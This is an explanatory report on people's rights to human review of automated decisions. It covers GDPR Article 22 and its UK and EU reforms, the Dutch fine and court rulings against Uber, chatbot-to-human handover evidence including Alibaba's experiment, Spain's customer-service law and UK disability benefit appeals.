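| Extra condition for sensitive data | Explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority |
| Right to human intervention | Certain under a contract or consent; otherwise it depends on the authorising law | For every significant solely automated decision |
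| Power to redefine meaningful involvement | None for ministers | Ministers, with Parliament's approval |

The UK therefore has weaker limits on automation and a more uniform route to human review. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about these decisions and provide the same three safeguards as in the EU. It applies even when a statute authorises the decision, so a British benefits claimant has a clearer right than many claimants in the EU. But people now have to do more to challenge decisions themselves, because fewer automated decisions are unlawful from the start. Green criticises individual rights of this kind for placing that burden on people.

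Article 22D lets ministers make regulations declaring that a type of case has, or lacks, meaningful human involvement. Ministers may add to the safeguards but may not amend Article 22C. They could still take a whole group of decisions outside Article 22C by declaring that a brief check counts as meaningful involvement. They could also tighten the rules by declaring that a reviewer who approves every decision is not meaningfully involved.

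The Act contains two other models. Law enforcement bodies may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review does not depend on the person learning of the decision or asking for a review, the first two stages at which people drop out, but the reviewer does not hear from them either. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. A decision is exempt from the rules if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", apparently even if nobody ever uses that opportunity.

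UK courts may take *SCHUFA* into account but do not have to follow it, because the ruling came after Brexit. A British lender that relies heavily on an outside score is therefore less certain who owes the applicant a review.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, contains the Commission's wording and the changes member states wanted. The Commission would replace the right in Article 22's opening with a statement that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under the three existing exceptions. It would also allow the contract exception even if a human could take the decision.

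AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The proposal would make them easier, because it would settle the argument about what counts as "necessary" under the contract exception in companies' favour. But it probably keeps the ban, since a rule that permits automated decisions in only three situations forbids them in all others.

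The right to human intervention would remain, and it might reach more people. A bank that now employs a clerk to stay outside Article 22 would have less reason to do so, and if it automated its decisions openly, it would have to offer its applicants a review. It is unclear whether many banks would switch.

Several member states objected to the new opening. The compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, keeps the prohibition and the individual right, and deals with the contract exception in recital 38. Under the June version, an organisation may automate a contractual decision that a human could also take, but should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. Companies would get most of what they argued for, but in the preamble, which has less legal force than the articles.

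The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes its main points on personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22, so the June draft remains the best guide to what the member states want on that article.

The European Parliament has not yet settled its own position. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The privacy group noyb has since analysed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules for its *Ranking* of members. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should agree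 its position in February. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that, and Article 22 stays unchanged until they produce a law.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as well as their use. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many that organisations use for recruitment, creditworthiness and access to essential services. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply whether or not a decision is solely automated, so an organisation cannot avoid them by adding a token human reviewer. However, they do not give the person affected a right to a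 review.

Article 86 does give that person a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has a legal or similar effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human signs off on the decision, so it could help the applicant whose bank relies on a clerk's sign-off. But it covers fewer systems than the GDPR's right to an explanation, and the applicant would still need another way to get the decision changed.

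Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, as NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Parliament adopted the postponement in June 2026 through a separate law on AI in the same package, and that law is already in force. The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter of the AI Act from the postponed duties, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so a company could argue that nobody can use it before December 2027.

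## How Article 22 has been enforced

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for letting software cut drivers off from their work and for telling them too little about it. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. That was Ireland's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023 for sending users' data to the United States. Uber is contesting its fine, which came six years after the drivers complained. The fine does not settle how an authority or a judge can tell a real human review from a token one, which an Amsterdam court had to decide in 2023.

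### Six years from complaint to fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint mainly concerned what Uber told drivers about their data, transfers of that data out of the EU, and automated decisions to disconnect drivers from the platform, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads the investigation. Uber's is in Amsterdam, so the CNIL forwarded the complaint to the Dutch authority. Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* reports that the Dutch authority had begun investigating at least the data transfers by April 2021.

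The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers. It dealt last with the automated decisions, which had cost drivers their income. Uber's conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, so the oldest suspensions were about eight years old when the authority fined Uber for those decisions.

The authority objected to two practices, which differ in how long the driver was locked out and in what Uber disputes.

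| | Suspected fraud | Low customer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| What set it off | For example, apparent detours to inflate fares, or accepting trips without intending to complete them | Ratings that Uber's system treated as too low |
| What the software did, according to the authority | Suspended the account temporarily | Suspended the account temporarily, or closed it permanently if the ratings stayed low |
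| Uber's answer | Suspensions were usually brief, and a human reviewed the case before any permanent deactivation | Uber never automated permanent deactivations |

In both situations the authority found what the CNIL calls a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The software detected a problem and blocked the account without anyone assessing the case first. The authority therefore did not need to judge the quality of a review. In 2025 it had consulted on guidance under which reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, but a process with no reviewer cannot meet that test.

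The authority also treated temporary suspensions as significant decisions in themselves, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn. Uber calls its suspensions brief, but outsiders could not check how long they lasted because neither side had published the full decision when the fine became public.

### What Uber disputes

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says that few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. A fine of about €6.5 million for each of those drivers does sound excessive, but the figure covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, probably a much larger group. The authority has not published a total either. It set the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the law allows up to 4%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising.

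The factual dispute is about permanent deactivation. The authority says software sometimes permanently closed the accounts of drivers with persistently low ratings, but Uber told Reuters that it had never automated such decisions. However, The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told DutchNews it "no longer" closes accounts permanently by automated means alone. That wording implies that it once did, although it may be the reporter's rather than Uber's. Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivation, the finding about temporary suspensions could stand.

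Uber told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The company said it now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October 2026), the latest official account, confirms that Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed, and that there is no final court decision.

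The law may have changed by the time there is one. Under the European Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22, Uber could more easily have argued that its contracts with drivers required automatic suspensions.

### How the Amsterdam courts tested Uber's reviewers

Uber had already relied on human reviewers in an earlier case, and two Dutch courts disagreed about them. In October 2020, drivers backed by the App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, took Uber to court in Amsterdam. According to The Next Web (2020), the union counted more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers had been dismissed from the app without an appeal.

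Uber told the district court that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and that Uber closed the account only if two team members agreed. The court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention and dismissed the claim, as the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains. The court based this finding on Uber's own description of the process.

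In a separate case in April 2021, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers within a week because the company had dismissed them by algorithm, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended the case, so the court issued a default judgment without examining the review process.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did examine Uber's human review, in a ruling of 4 April 2023 on the first group's case. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and told them that its decision to close their accounts was final. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process. Software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then decided whether to confirm it. Their protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's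 output first. On paper this was a respectable review, since it came before the permanent decision and the reviewers could reject the software's finding.

The appeal court asked what the reviewers had done in these four cases. For three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that there were no examples or figures for other drivers whom the Krakow team had spoken to between a first block and a final decision. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, so the three decisions were solely automated and broke Article 22.

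The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

This test is more demanding than the district court's, and more useful. A company's protocols show what reviewers are supposed to do. The appeal court expected Uber to show whether reviewers spoke to the driver and how often such conversations change the result, which only the company can easily prove. That partly solves the problem of the bank clerk who clicks "confirm". It also makes sense to look for an interview, because a driver may know why a route was longer than usual.

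But an interview does not make a decision correct. A reviewer could listen politely to a driver and still follow the software, and the court would have decided the fourth driver's case the same way unless there was evidence of that. The ruling also meant that this driver was no longer entitled to the explanation that the other three could demand. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on this ruling and two related ones from the same day, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. When an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a human formally takes, the person affected has just as much reason to want to know how the algorithm works. Metikoš points out that the Austrian authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020.

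The ruling and the fine also differ on fraud. The appeal court had found that three permanent closures for fraud were solely automated, but the authority's published findings on suspected fraud cover only temporary suspensions, and they mention permanent closures only for low ratings. This would make sense if the authority looked only for processes with no human at all, because the Krakow team was involved in permanent fraud decisions. If so, a token reviewer still gave Uber some protection from the regulator after a court had discounted that review.

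### An explanation instead of an account

The three drivers who won in 2023 had asked the court for information about the decisions. It ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind them and how much weight those factors carried in general, so that the drivers could understand the decisions and challenge them. Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company that lost a similar case the same day, had argued that this would expose trade secrets. The court agreed that companies may protect such secrets, but ruled that they may not withhold everything.

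Uber did not comply for two of the drivers. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the district court found in October 2023 that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. At that rate, Uber had been in default for 146 days. ADCU supported the drivers, so its account is partisan, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by an EU agency, gives the same figures.

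ADCU says Uber had sent the drivers more details of its human review but nothing about the profiling. The appeal court had already dismissed that review as symbolic. Uber also tried again to argue that the decisions had not been automated. The judge refused to cap the penalties and wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. Three years after going to court, two drivers who had won still did not know why the software had flagged them.

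### Credit scores, credit cards and couriers

Outside ride-hailing, authorities have used Article 22 mostly against companies that assess credit. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found that the credit scoring company KSV1870's automated scoring was unlawful under the article. The decision applied the approach the EU's Court of Justice took in *SCHUFA* to a second credit scorer. German courts have ruled similarly, according to PPC Land. In November 2025 one ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

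Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 because the company did not properly explain why its software had refused credit card applications from customers with good credit. The customers had asked for an explanation, which is the first step towards human review.

Italy's authority, the Garante, acted against delivery platforms much earlier. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because couriers had no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest decisions by its algorithms, including decisions that shut them out of work. It fined Deliveroo €2.5 million the same summer. In 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million, after an investigation prompted by a courier's death in a road accident. After he died, the platform had sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account. Three years after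 the first fine, the Garante again found that Foodinho's couriers had no adequate way to reach a human.

### Why a count of fines would not settle the matter

Counting the fines that cite Article 22 would be a poor measure of its enforcement. Enforcement Tracker, a public database, ranks 3,059 GDPR fines and lists the articles that the authorities cited. It lists the €10 million fine against Uber under Articles 12 and 13, which concern information, although that fine arose from the same complaint as the fine of 2026. The count would also omit the order against KSV1870 and the Amsterdam ruling, because neither is a fine.

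A fine can cover one refusal or many thousands, and a list of fines doesn't show how often people ask for a review or how often a review reverses the decision. Authorities see only the cases people bring to them, and a driver who asks for a review and gets no reply will often look for other work instead of complaining.

In a survey that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know about their right to human intervention. Fines were also rare, at 0.03% of the authority's cases from 2018 to 2023, according to European statistics cited by PPC Land. Those cases cover all of data protection law, and many were no doubt trivial or settled in other ways. Still, a company that ignored Article 22 in those years had little reason to expect a fine.

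### What the drivers have gained

The French drivers complained in 2020 and have so far received no money from the fine, the largest on record under Article 22. If the fine survives the appeal, it will go to the Dutch state, but it could still be reduced or annulled. An analysis from May 2026, also cited by PPC Land, found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or was under challenge. The authority did not announce a review of the old suspensions, so the fine has done nothing to correct the case of a driver whom the software wrongly accused of fraud in 2019.

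Drivers who want compensation have to sue for it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action. A Dutch foundation has already brought a different collective claim. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, the foundation argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. Oxera, a consultancy the foundation hired, provisionally estimates that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, and puts the average loss at €7,508 a year. A person can reconsider a closed account but could hardly review every ride offer before it goes out, so if the foundation wins, drivers are more likely to get money or a different pay system than human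 review.

Uber changed its practice in 2022, before it was fined, so the fine cannot have been the cause. The complaint, the lawsuits, the investigation or Uber's own reasons may have contributed. A large fine could still persuade other companies to put people in charge of such decisions, but they may hire the kind of reviewer Uber described in Amsterdam, as Green would expect. The drivers in that case needed a union's support and two and a half years of litigation to show that the review was token, and few people who lose an account or are refused a credit card can manage that.

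## Getting from a chatbot to a human agent in customer service

Few people go to court over a missing parcel or a wrong phone bill. Whether customers with these problems can talk to a human depends mostly on how the company has set up its chatbot, and the company pays for every minute of staff time. The best evidence on how well the transfer from chatbot to human works comes from a large randomised experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company.

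### How a handover works

A chatbot can transfer customers to a human agent when they ask for one. It can also start the transfer itself when it detects that it is failing, for example because it cannot interpret a message, the customer raises a subject it does not cover, or the customer's wording turns angry.

The system must then choose the right team, put the customer in that team's queue and show the agent the conversation so far. If it chooses the wrong team, the customer queues twice. If the agent cannot see the conversation, the customer has to explain the problem again.

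Astvansh (2025), in *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents*, analysed 478,781 customer service chats at an American shoe retailer from September 2020 to August 2021. The retailer's basic bot, which predates today's language models, passed customers to a human agent if they asked for one or if it could not understand them. Of the 438,712 chats that began with the bot, 22% reached a human. In those chats, the bot wrote 61% of the messages and the agent wrote 10%.

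Some of the 78% of customers who stayed with the bot may have asked for a human and not got one. The words "transfer", "fail", "business", "hours" and "sorry" formed one of the main topics in the bot's messages, which suggests that people asked for an agent when none was on duty. Astvansh identified transfers by the agents' standard greeting, so the 78% would include any customer who received only an apology.

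Astvansh concludes that customers prefer a human for questions about shipping and payment, because those topics appear in the agents' messages but not in the bot's. This is weak evidence of a preference, because the retailer may not have programmed the bot to discuss those topics, leaving customers no choice.

### Containment and customers who give up

The containment rate is the share of chatbot conversations that end without a human agent. At the shoe retailer it was 78%. Managers may be tempted to target this rate because it is easy to calculate and tracks the staff time that a bot saves, but it counts customers who give up in disgust as well as those whose problems are solved.

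In the invented example below, 1,000 customers contact a company's bot, which can solve 400 of their problems. The company then moves the option to speak to an agent into a submenu, and twice as many customers give up.

| Invented example | Bot solves | Reach an agent | Give up | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent option on the first screen | 400 | 400 | 200 | 60% |
| Agent option in a submenu | 400 | 200 | 400 | 80% |

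The bot is no better than before, but its containment rate has risen by 20 percentage points and the agents have half as much work. If agents solve 80% of the problems that reach them, 160 more customers now have an unsolved problem. A company that rewards managers for containment would reward them for this result.

Repeat contacts are a better measure. If customers come back about the same problem within a week, the first conversation probably did not solve it. But repeat contacts miss people who paid an incorrect bill or switched to a competitor. To find them, the company would have to follow up with customers who abandoned the chat.

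A survey of 400 people suggests that the gap between containment and solved problems could be large. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) asked them in two waves to describe a recent encounter with a chatbot or a live agent. Chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests, depending on the wave, and live agents 79% to 87%. Respondents were relying on memory, and people may take harder problems to one channel than to the other, so the survey does not show that an agent would have solved everything the chatbots failed to solve.

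Chatbots were much faster to reach than live agents. Between 77% and 79% of chatbot users said they waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who used a live agent. These figures cover the wait for a first response and don't measure how long people waited for a human after the bot had failed.

### Why people avoid a bot that may fail

A customer who cares only about time should sometimes start with an unreliable bot. The average time it takes is:

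**time with the bot + chance that it fails × (wait for an agent + time with the agent)**

Suppose the bot, the queue and the conversation with an agent each take 20 seconds. Going straight to an agent takes 40 seconds. Starting with a bot that succeeds half the time also takes 40 seconds on average, because half of its users still need an agent. If the bot succeeds three quarters of the time, the average falls to 30 seconds and the bot is the better choice.

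Kagan and his co-authors tested whether people choose the option that minimises their time. Each participant made 33 choices between an agent and a bot, with variations in the bot's success rate, its speed and the wait after it failed. Participants had to sit through three of their choices in real time before they could collect their payment, so slower choices meant a longer wait. When the bot was faster on average, the share who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would have been if everyone had minimised their time.

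Most of this reluctance had little to do with AI. People avoided the two-stage option even when nothing identified it as a bot and they knew how long each stage would last, so they disliked the transfer itself. They avoided it more when they were unsure whether they would need the second stage. When Kagan and colleagues offered a bot and a human that performed equally well, 56 of 113 people chose the human. Labeling the first stage a chatbot significantly reduced its use only when the waits were longer.

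Showing people the average total wait for each option made them more willing to try the bot. A bot that admitted when it could not help also attracted more users than one that always offered an answer, but only when waits were short. The researchers recommend giving customers faster access to an agent after a bot has failed. These results give companies a commercial reason to make handovers work well, whereas a containment target encourages the opposite.

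Every participant in the experiment was certain to get a solution within a couple of minutes, which real customer service does not guarantee. Customers who suspect that no human is behind the bot have a better reason to avoid it than the participants had.

Gartner (2026), a research company that advises managers, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Half said that generative AI made customer service easier, but 87% said it was essential that companies that use generative AI also offer access to a human. Customers unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a human if needed might change their minds.

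The 87% is weak evidence on its own, because respondents give up nothing by asking for an extra option. Their behavior is more informative. In a second release from the same survey, Gartner (2026) reported that 49% would have been willing to use a company's chatbot, but only 7% had used one in their latest contact with customer service. Part of this gap is presumably because many companies had no chatbot. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience.

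### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba tested an AI agent on Taobao, its main shopping platform, in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The workers were remote freelancers who typically handled about three chats at once. They answered every customer themselves for the first two weeks of the month. From 15 August, 302 of them, chosen at random, also supervised the AI agent, while the other 345 carried on as before.

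The AI agent used a large language model to work out what the customer wanted, ask questions and apply the company's standard solutions. It took only routine chats, about 6% of the total. One algorithm monitored its conversations for signs of frustration and another for requests beyond its abilities. Either could hand the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in at any time. Each chat already had its own supervisor, so Alibaba did not have to transfer customers to another team, which they dislike. Companies without such supervisors would probably get worse results.

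Random assignment makes the overall comparison fairly reliable. Routine chats in the AI group were about 15% shorter, and customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance. When the researchers analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Their conclusion that the AI had little effect on whether customers' problems were solved is therefore less certain than the findings on speed and ratings.

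To see where the ratings fell, Wang and colleagues grouped 11,069 of the AI agent's chats by whether and why a human took over. They matched each chat to a similar one that a worker in the control group had handled alone, using twelve characteristics of the customer, the worker and the chat, such as how upset the customer's first message sounded. The table shows how the AI agent's chats differed from their matches.

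| Why a human took over | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm detected frustration | 8.6% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| No human took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

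(The paper gives different percentages for duration, such as 64.6% instead of 48%, because it reads logarithmic estimates directly as percentages.)

The technical handovers worked well. Customers whose requests were too difficult for the AI were about as satisfied as those who had a human from the start, and no more likely to contact customer service again, although they spent longer in the chat.

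A containment rate would count the chats without a handover as successes. They took about half as long as the chats they were matched with and led to no more repeat contacts than those chats did, which suggests that the AI usually solved the problem. Yet customers rated them almost as badly as the chats in which customers had become frustrated. There were so many chats without a handover that they account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall in ratings. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the AI's style of communication. That is plausible, but repeat contacts don't measure how many people gave up, and only 17% of customers across the whole experiment left a rating.

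### Why handover after frustration often fails

Chats in which the algorithm detected frustration had the worst results on every measure. Among these 954 customers, a rise of six percentage points means about 57 more people had to contact Taobao again.

The algorithm tended to detect frustration late in the conversation, when the customer was already annoyed, so a human often took over only after a long, unproductive exchange. Requests beyond the AI's abilities usually became apparent much earlier, and workers who stepped in on their own initiative also did so earlier.

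The workers also seem to have made less effort in these chats. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 after the other handovers. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess the workers' messages and checked a sample of its judgements against those of human readers. The model classed the workers as proactive in 44% of the frustrated chats and in 57% to 58% of the others. In the frustrated chats, workers asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about as much empathy. The researchers suggest that workers saw these customers as a lost cause.

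Two other findings are weaker evidence. The workers also accounted for a smaller share of the exchanges in frustrated chats, but that would happen after any late handover, because the AI has already handled much of the conversation. They replied about a second more slowly than after technical handovers, but that difference is within the margin of error.

Matching cannot fully separate the effect of late handover from differences between customers. The researchers could match chats on how upset the first message sounded, but not on whether the customer would become angry later. Some customers who became frustrated with the AI would have been difficult for a human too, while many of those they were matched with stayed calm throughout. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the harm from the AI and the late handover. Workers who stepped in early may also have picked chats they thought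 they could save. Alibaba would have to vary the timing of handovers at random to find out how much it matters.

Even so, the case for handing chats over earlier is reasonable, since it fits what the workers did and common sense about angry people. But earlier handovers would not restore the overall ratings. If the frustrated chats had gone as well as those in which workers stepped in, the average rating for the AI's chats would have risen by only about 0.03 points. The change would benefit a small group of customers, who also had the most trouble getting their problems solved.

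Alibaba developed this AI agent in May 2024. A current model would probably need fewer technical handovers and might annoy fewer customers, but it would not necessarily change how a worker with two other chats open responds to a customer who is already furious.

### Do chatbots free staff for harder cases?

Companies argue that bots answer at once and leave staff more time for customers with difficult problems. The survey by Kagan and his co-authors supports the first claim. The Alibaba experiment is a good test of the second, because the same workers supervised the AI and handled the chats it could not take.

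Those more difficult chats improved when workers also supervised the AI. Customers rated them 0.09 points higher than customers in the control group did, and the chats were about 2% shorter. The workers switched to other conversations slightly less often and spent about six seconds less per chat away from the customer. These gains were small, but such chats made up 94% of the total. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster and the average rating did not clearly change.

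So the companies' argument is right about Alibaba, but customers did not share the benefits equally. People with routine questions gave ratings 0.41 points lower as workers gave slightly more attention to people with unusual ones. Pay may have contributed. Wang and colleagues mention a quality bonus only for chats that the AI could not take, which would give workers a reason to concentrate on those.

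The benefit also depends on what the company does with the time it saves. In the experiment, workers had about as many chats open at once as before, and a chat that the AI handled counted fully towards their workload. A company might instead prefer to employ fewer people. Kagan and his co-authors estimate that encouraging more customers to use the bot could reduce staffing costs by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy system. If a company uses all the saved time to cut staff, the remaining agents will have no extra time for hard cases.

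AI can also help agents without making customers go through a bot first. Harvard's D3 Institute describes a study in which agents who received AI-suggested replies responded 22% faster, and their messages scored higher for empathy.

### Legal rights to a human agent

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, which customer service problems such as a late parcel rarely have. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reports that a European Commission review found no general EU right to insist on a human when a company uses a chatbot. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* points to sector-specific rules in EU laws on consumer credit and on financial services sold at a distance.

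The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers the distance selling of financial services, such as a loan taken out online. If the seller uses a chatbot or automated advice, the customer can ask for human intervention to better understand how the contract would affect their finances, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* explains that the right applies before the customer signs and, "if justifiable", afterwards. It should help someone who is unsure about a loan, but is less likely to help an existing customer whose bank's chatbot cannot deal with a disputed charge.

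Member states had to put the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Ireland missed the December deadline. Its finance minister signed national rules in 2026 that let customers speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot when buying financial products, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

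Spain's Law 10/2025 (BOE, 2025) goes much further. It covers energy, water, passenger transport, post, telecommunications and finance, as well as large companies in other sectors. Companies may not rely on automated answering alone. Customers who phone or write online can ask for a human at any point in the conversation, and the option must be in the main menu. If the agent does not satisfy them, they can ask for a supervisor, who must join the same conversation or, if that takes more than three minutes, contact them later the same working day.

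The law also sets a time limit, but the wording is ambiguous. Companies must ensure that 95% of requests for a human receive an answer "on average" in under three minutes. This could mean that 95% of customers each wait less than three minutes, or that the average wait among that 95% is below three minutes. Under the second reading, a company would comply if half of those customers waited one minute and half waited four and a half, because the average would be 2.75 minutes.

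Spanish customers get two protections that Article 22 does not spell out. A company that provides a continuing service, such as electricity, generally may not cut a customer off while it considers the customer's complaint about the reason for the cutoff. The Spanish law also requires the company to prove that it complied, so the customer does not have to find out what happened inside the call centre.

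A human agent may answer quickly without solving the problem, as Aiesha Knowles found at Uber. The Spanish law tries to address this by requiring trained staff and a reasoned reply to each complaint, normally within 15 working days, or within five days if it concerns a bill. But the text in the BOE does not require the agent who answers to have the power to fix the problem. The three-minute figures will also leave out customers who give up before they find the right menu option.

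The law took effect on 28 December 2025, but companies have twelve months to adapt their services (KPMG, 2026). The law's preamble still mentions six months, but *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) confirmed in October that the period ends on 28 December 2026.

After that, most companies will have to measure their service every year, hire an accredited auditor to check the figures, and publish the results. Smaller companies may do this every two years, and financial companies are exempt from this part of the law because they have their own supervisors. The first full-year evaluations should cover 2027, and companies would have to make them available to the authorities by the end of March 2028.

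## Appeals against automated benefits decisions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already publishes the kind of figures that Spain will soon require from companies, tracking benefits decisions through each stage of an appeal. Most people who reach a tribunal hearing about a disability benefit win, but very few get that far. Officials make the DWP's decisions, whereas in Michigan and Australia software applied one faulty rule to very large numbers of people. In the Netherlands, software helped select the parents whom officials investigated. Appeals did much less to correct errors on that scale.

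### From a refused disability claim to a tribunal

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. A health professional assesses the claimant and recommends a score, and a case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) then makes the decision, as DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) explains. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, states that DWP does not make solely automated decisions. The PIP figures therefore mostly measure how well appeals correct mistakes made by human decision-makers.

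A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask DWP for a "mandatory reconsideration", normally within a month. DWP then looks at the whole case again, along with any new evidence. The claimant can appeal to a tribunal, which is independent of DWP, only after this reconsideration. The table uses figures from DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) for decisions made after an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025.

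| Stage | New claims and transfers from the older benefit | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Decisions that claimants ask DWP to reconsider | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that change the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that lead to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which DWP gives way before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
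| Hearings that the claimant wins | 65% | 80% |
| All decisions overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

Out of 1,000 decisions in the first column, claimants ask DWP to reconsider about 200, and DWP changes roughly 30 of those. About 70 go to appeal. DWP concedes about 13 of these before a hearing, and claimants win about 30 at a hearing. These numbers will rise a little because some recent cases are still in progress. They do not show how many of the other decisions were wrong, since 54% of the 3.6 million decisions gave the claimant an award and many people had no reason to complain.

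The appeals in which DWP changes its decision before the hearing are harder to excuse. This happens in 45% of appeals that follow a review of an existing award, even though DWP has only recently reconsidered the same decision. New evidence probably accounts for some of these changes, but a claimant who accepted the result of the reconsideration could not know that lodging an appeal might be enough to change it.

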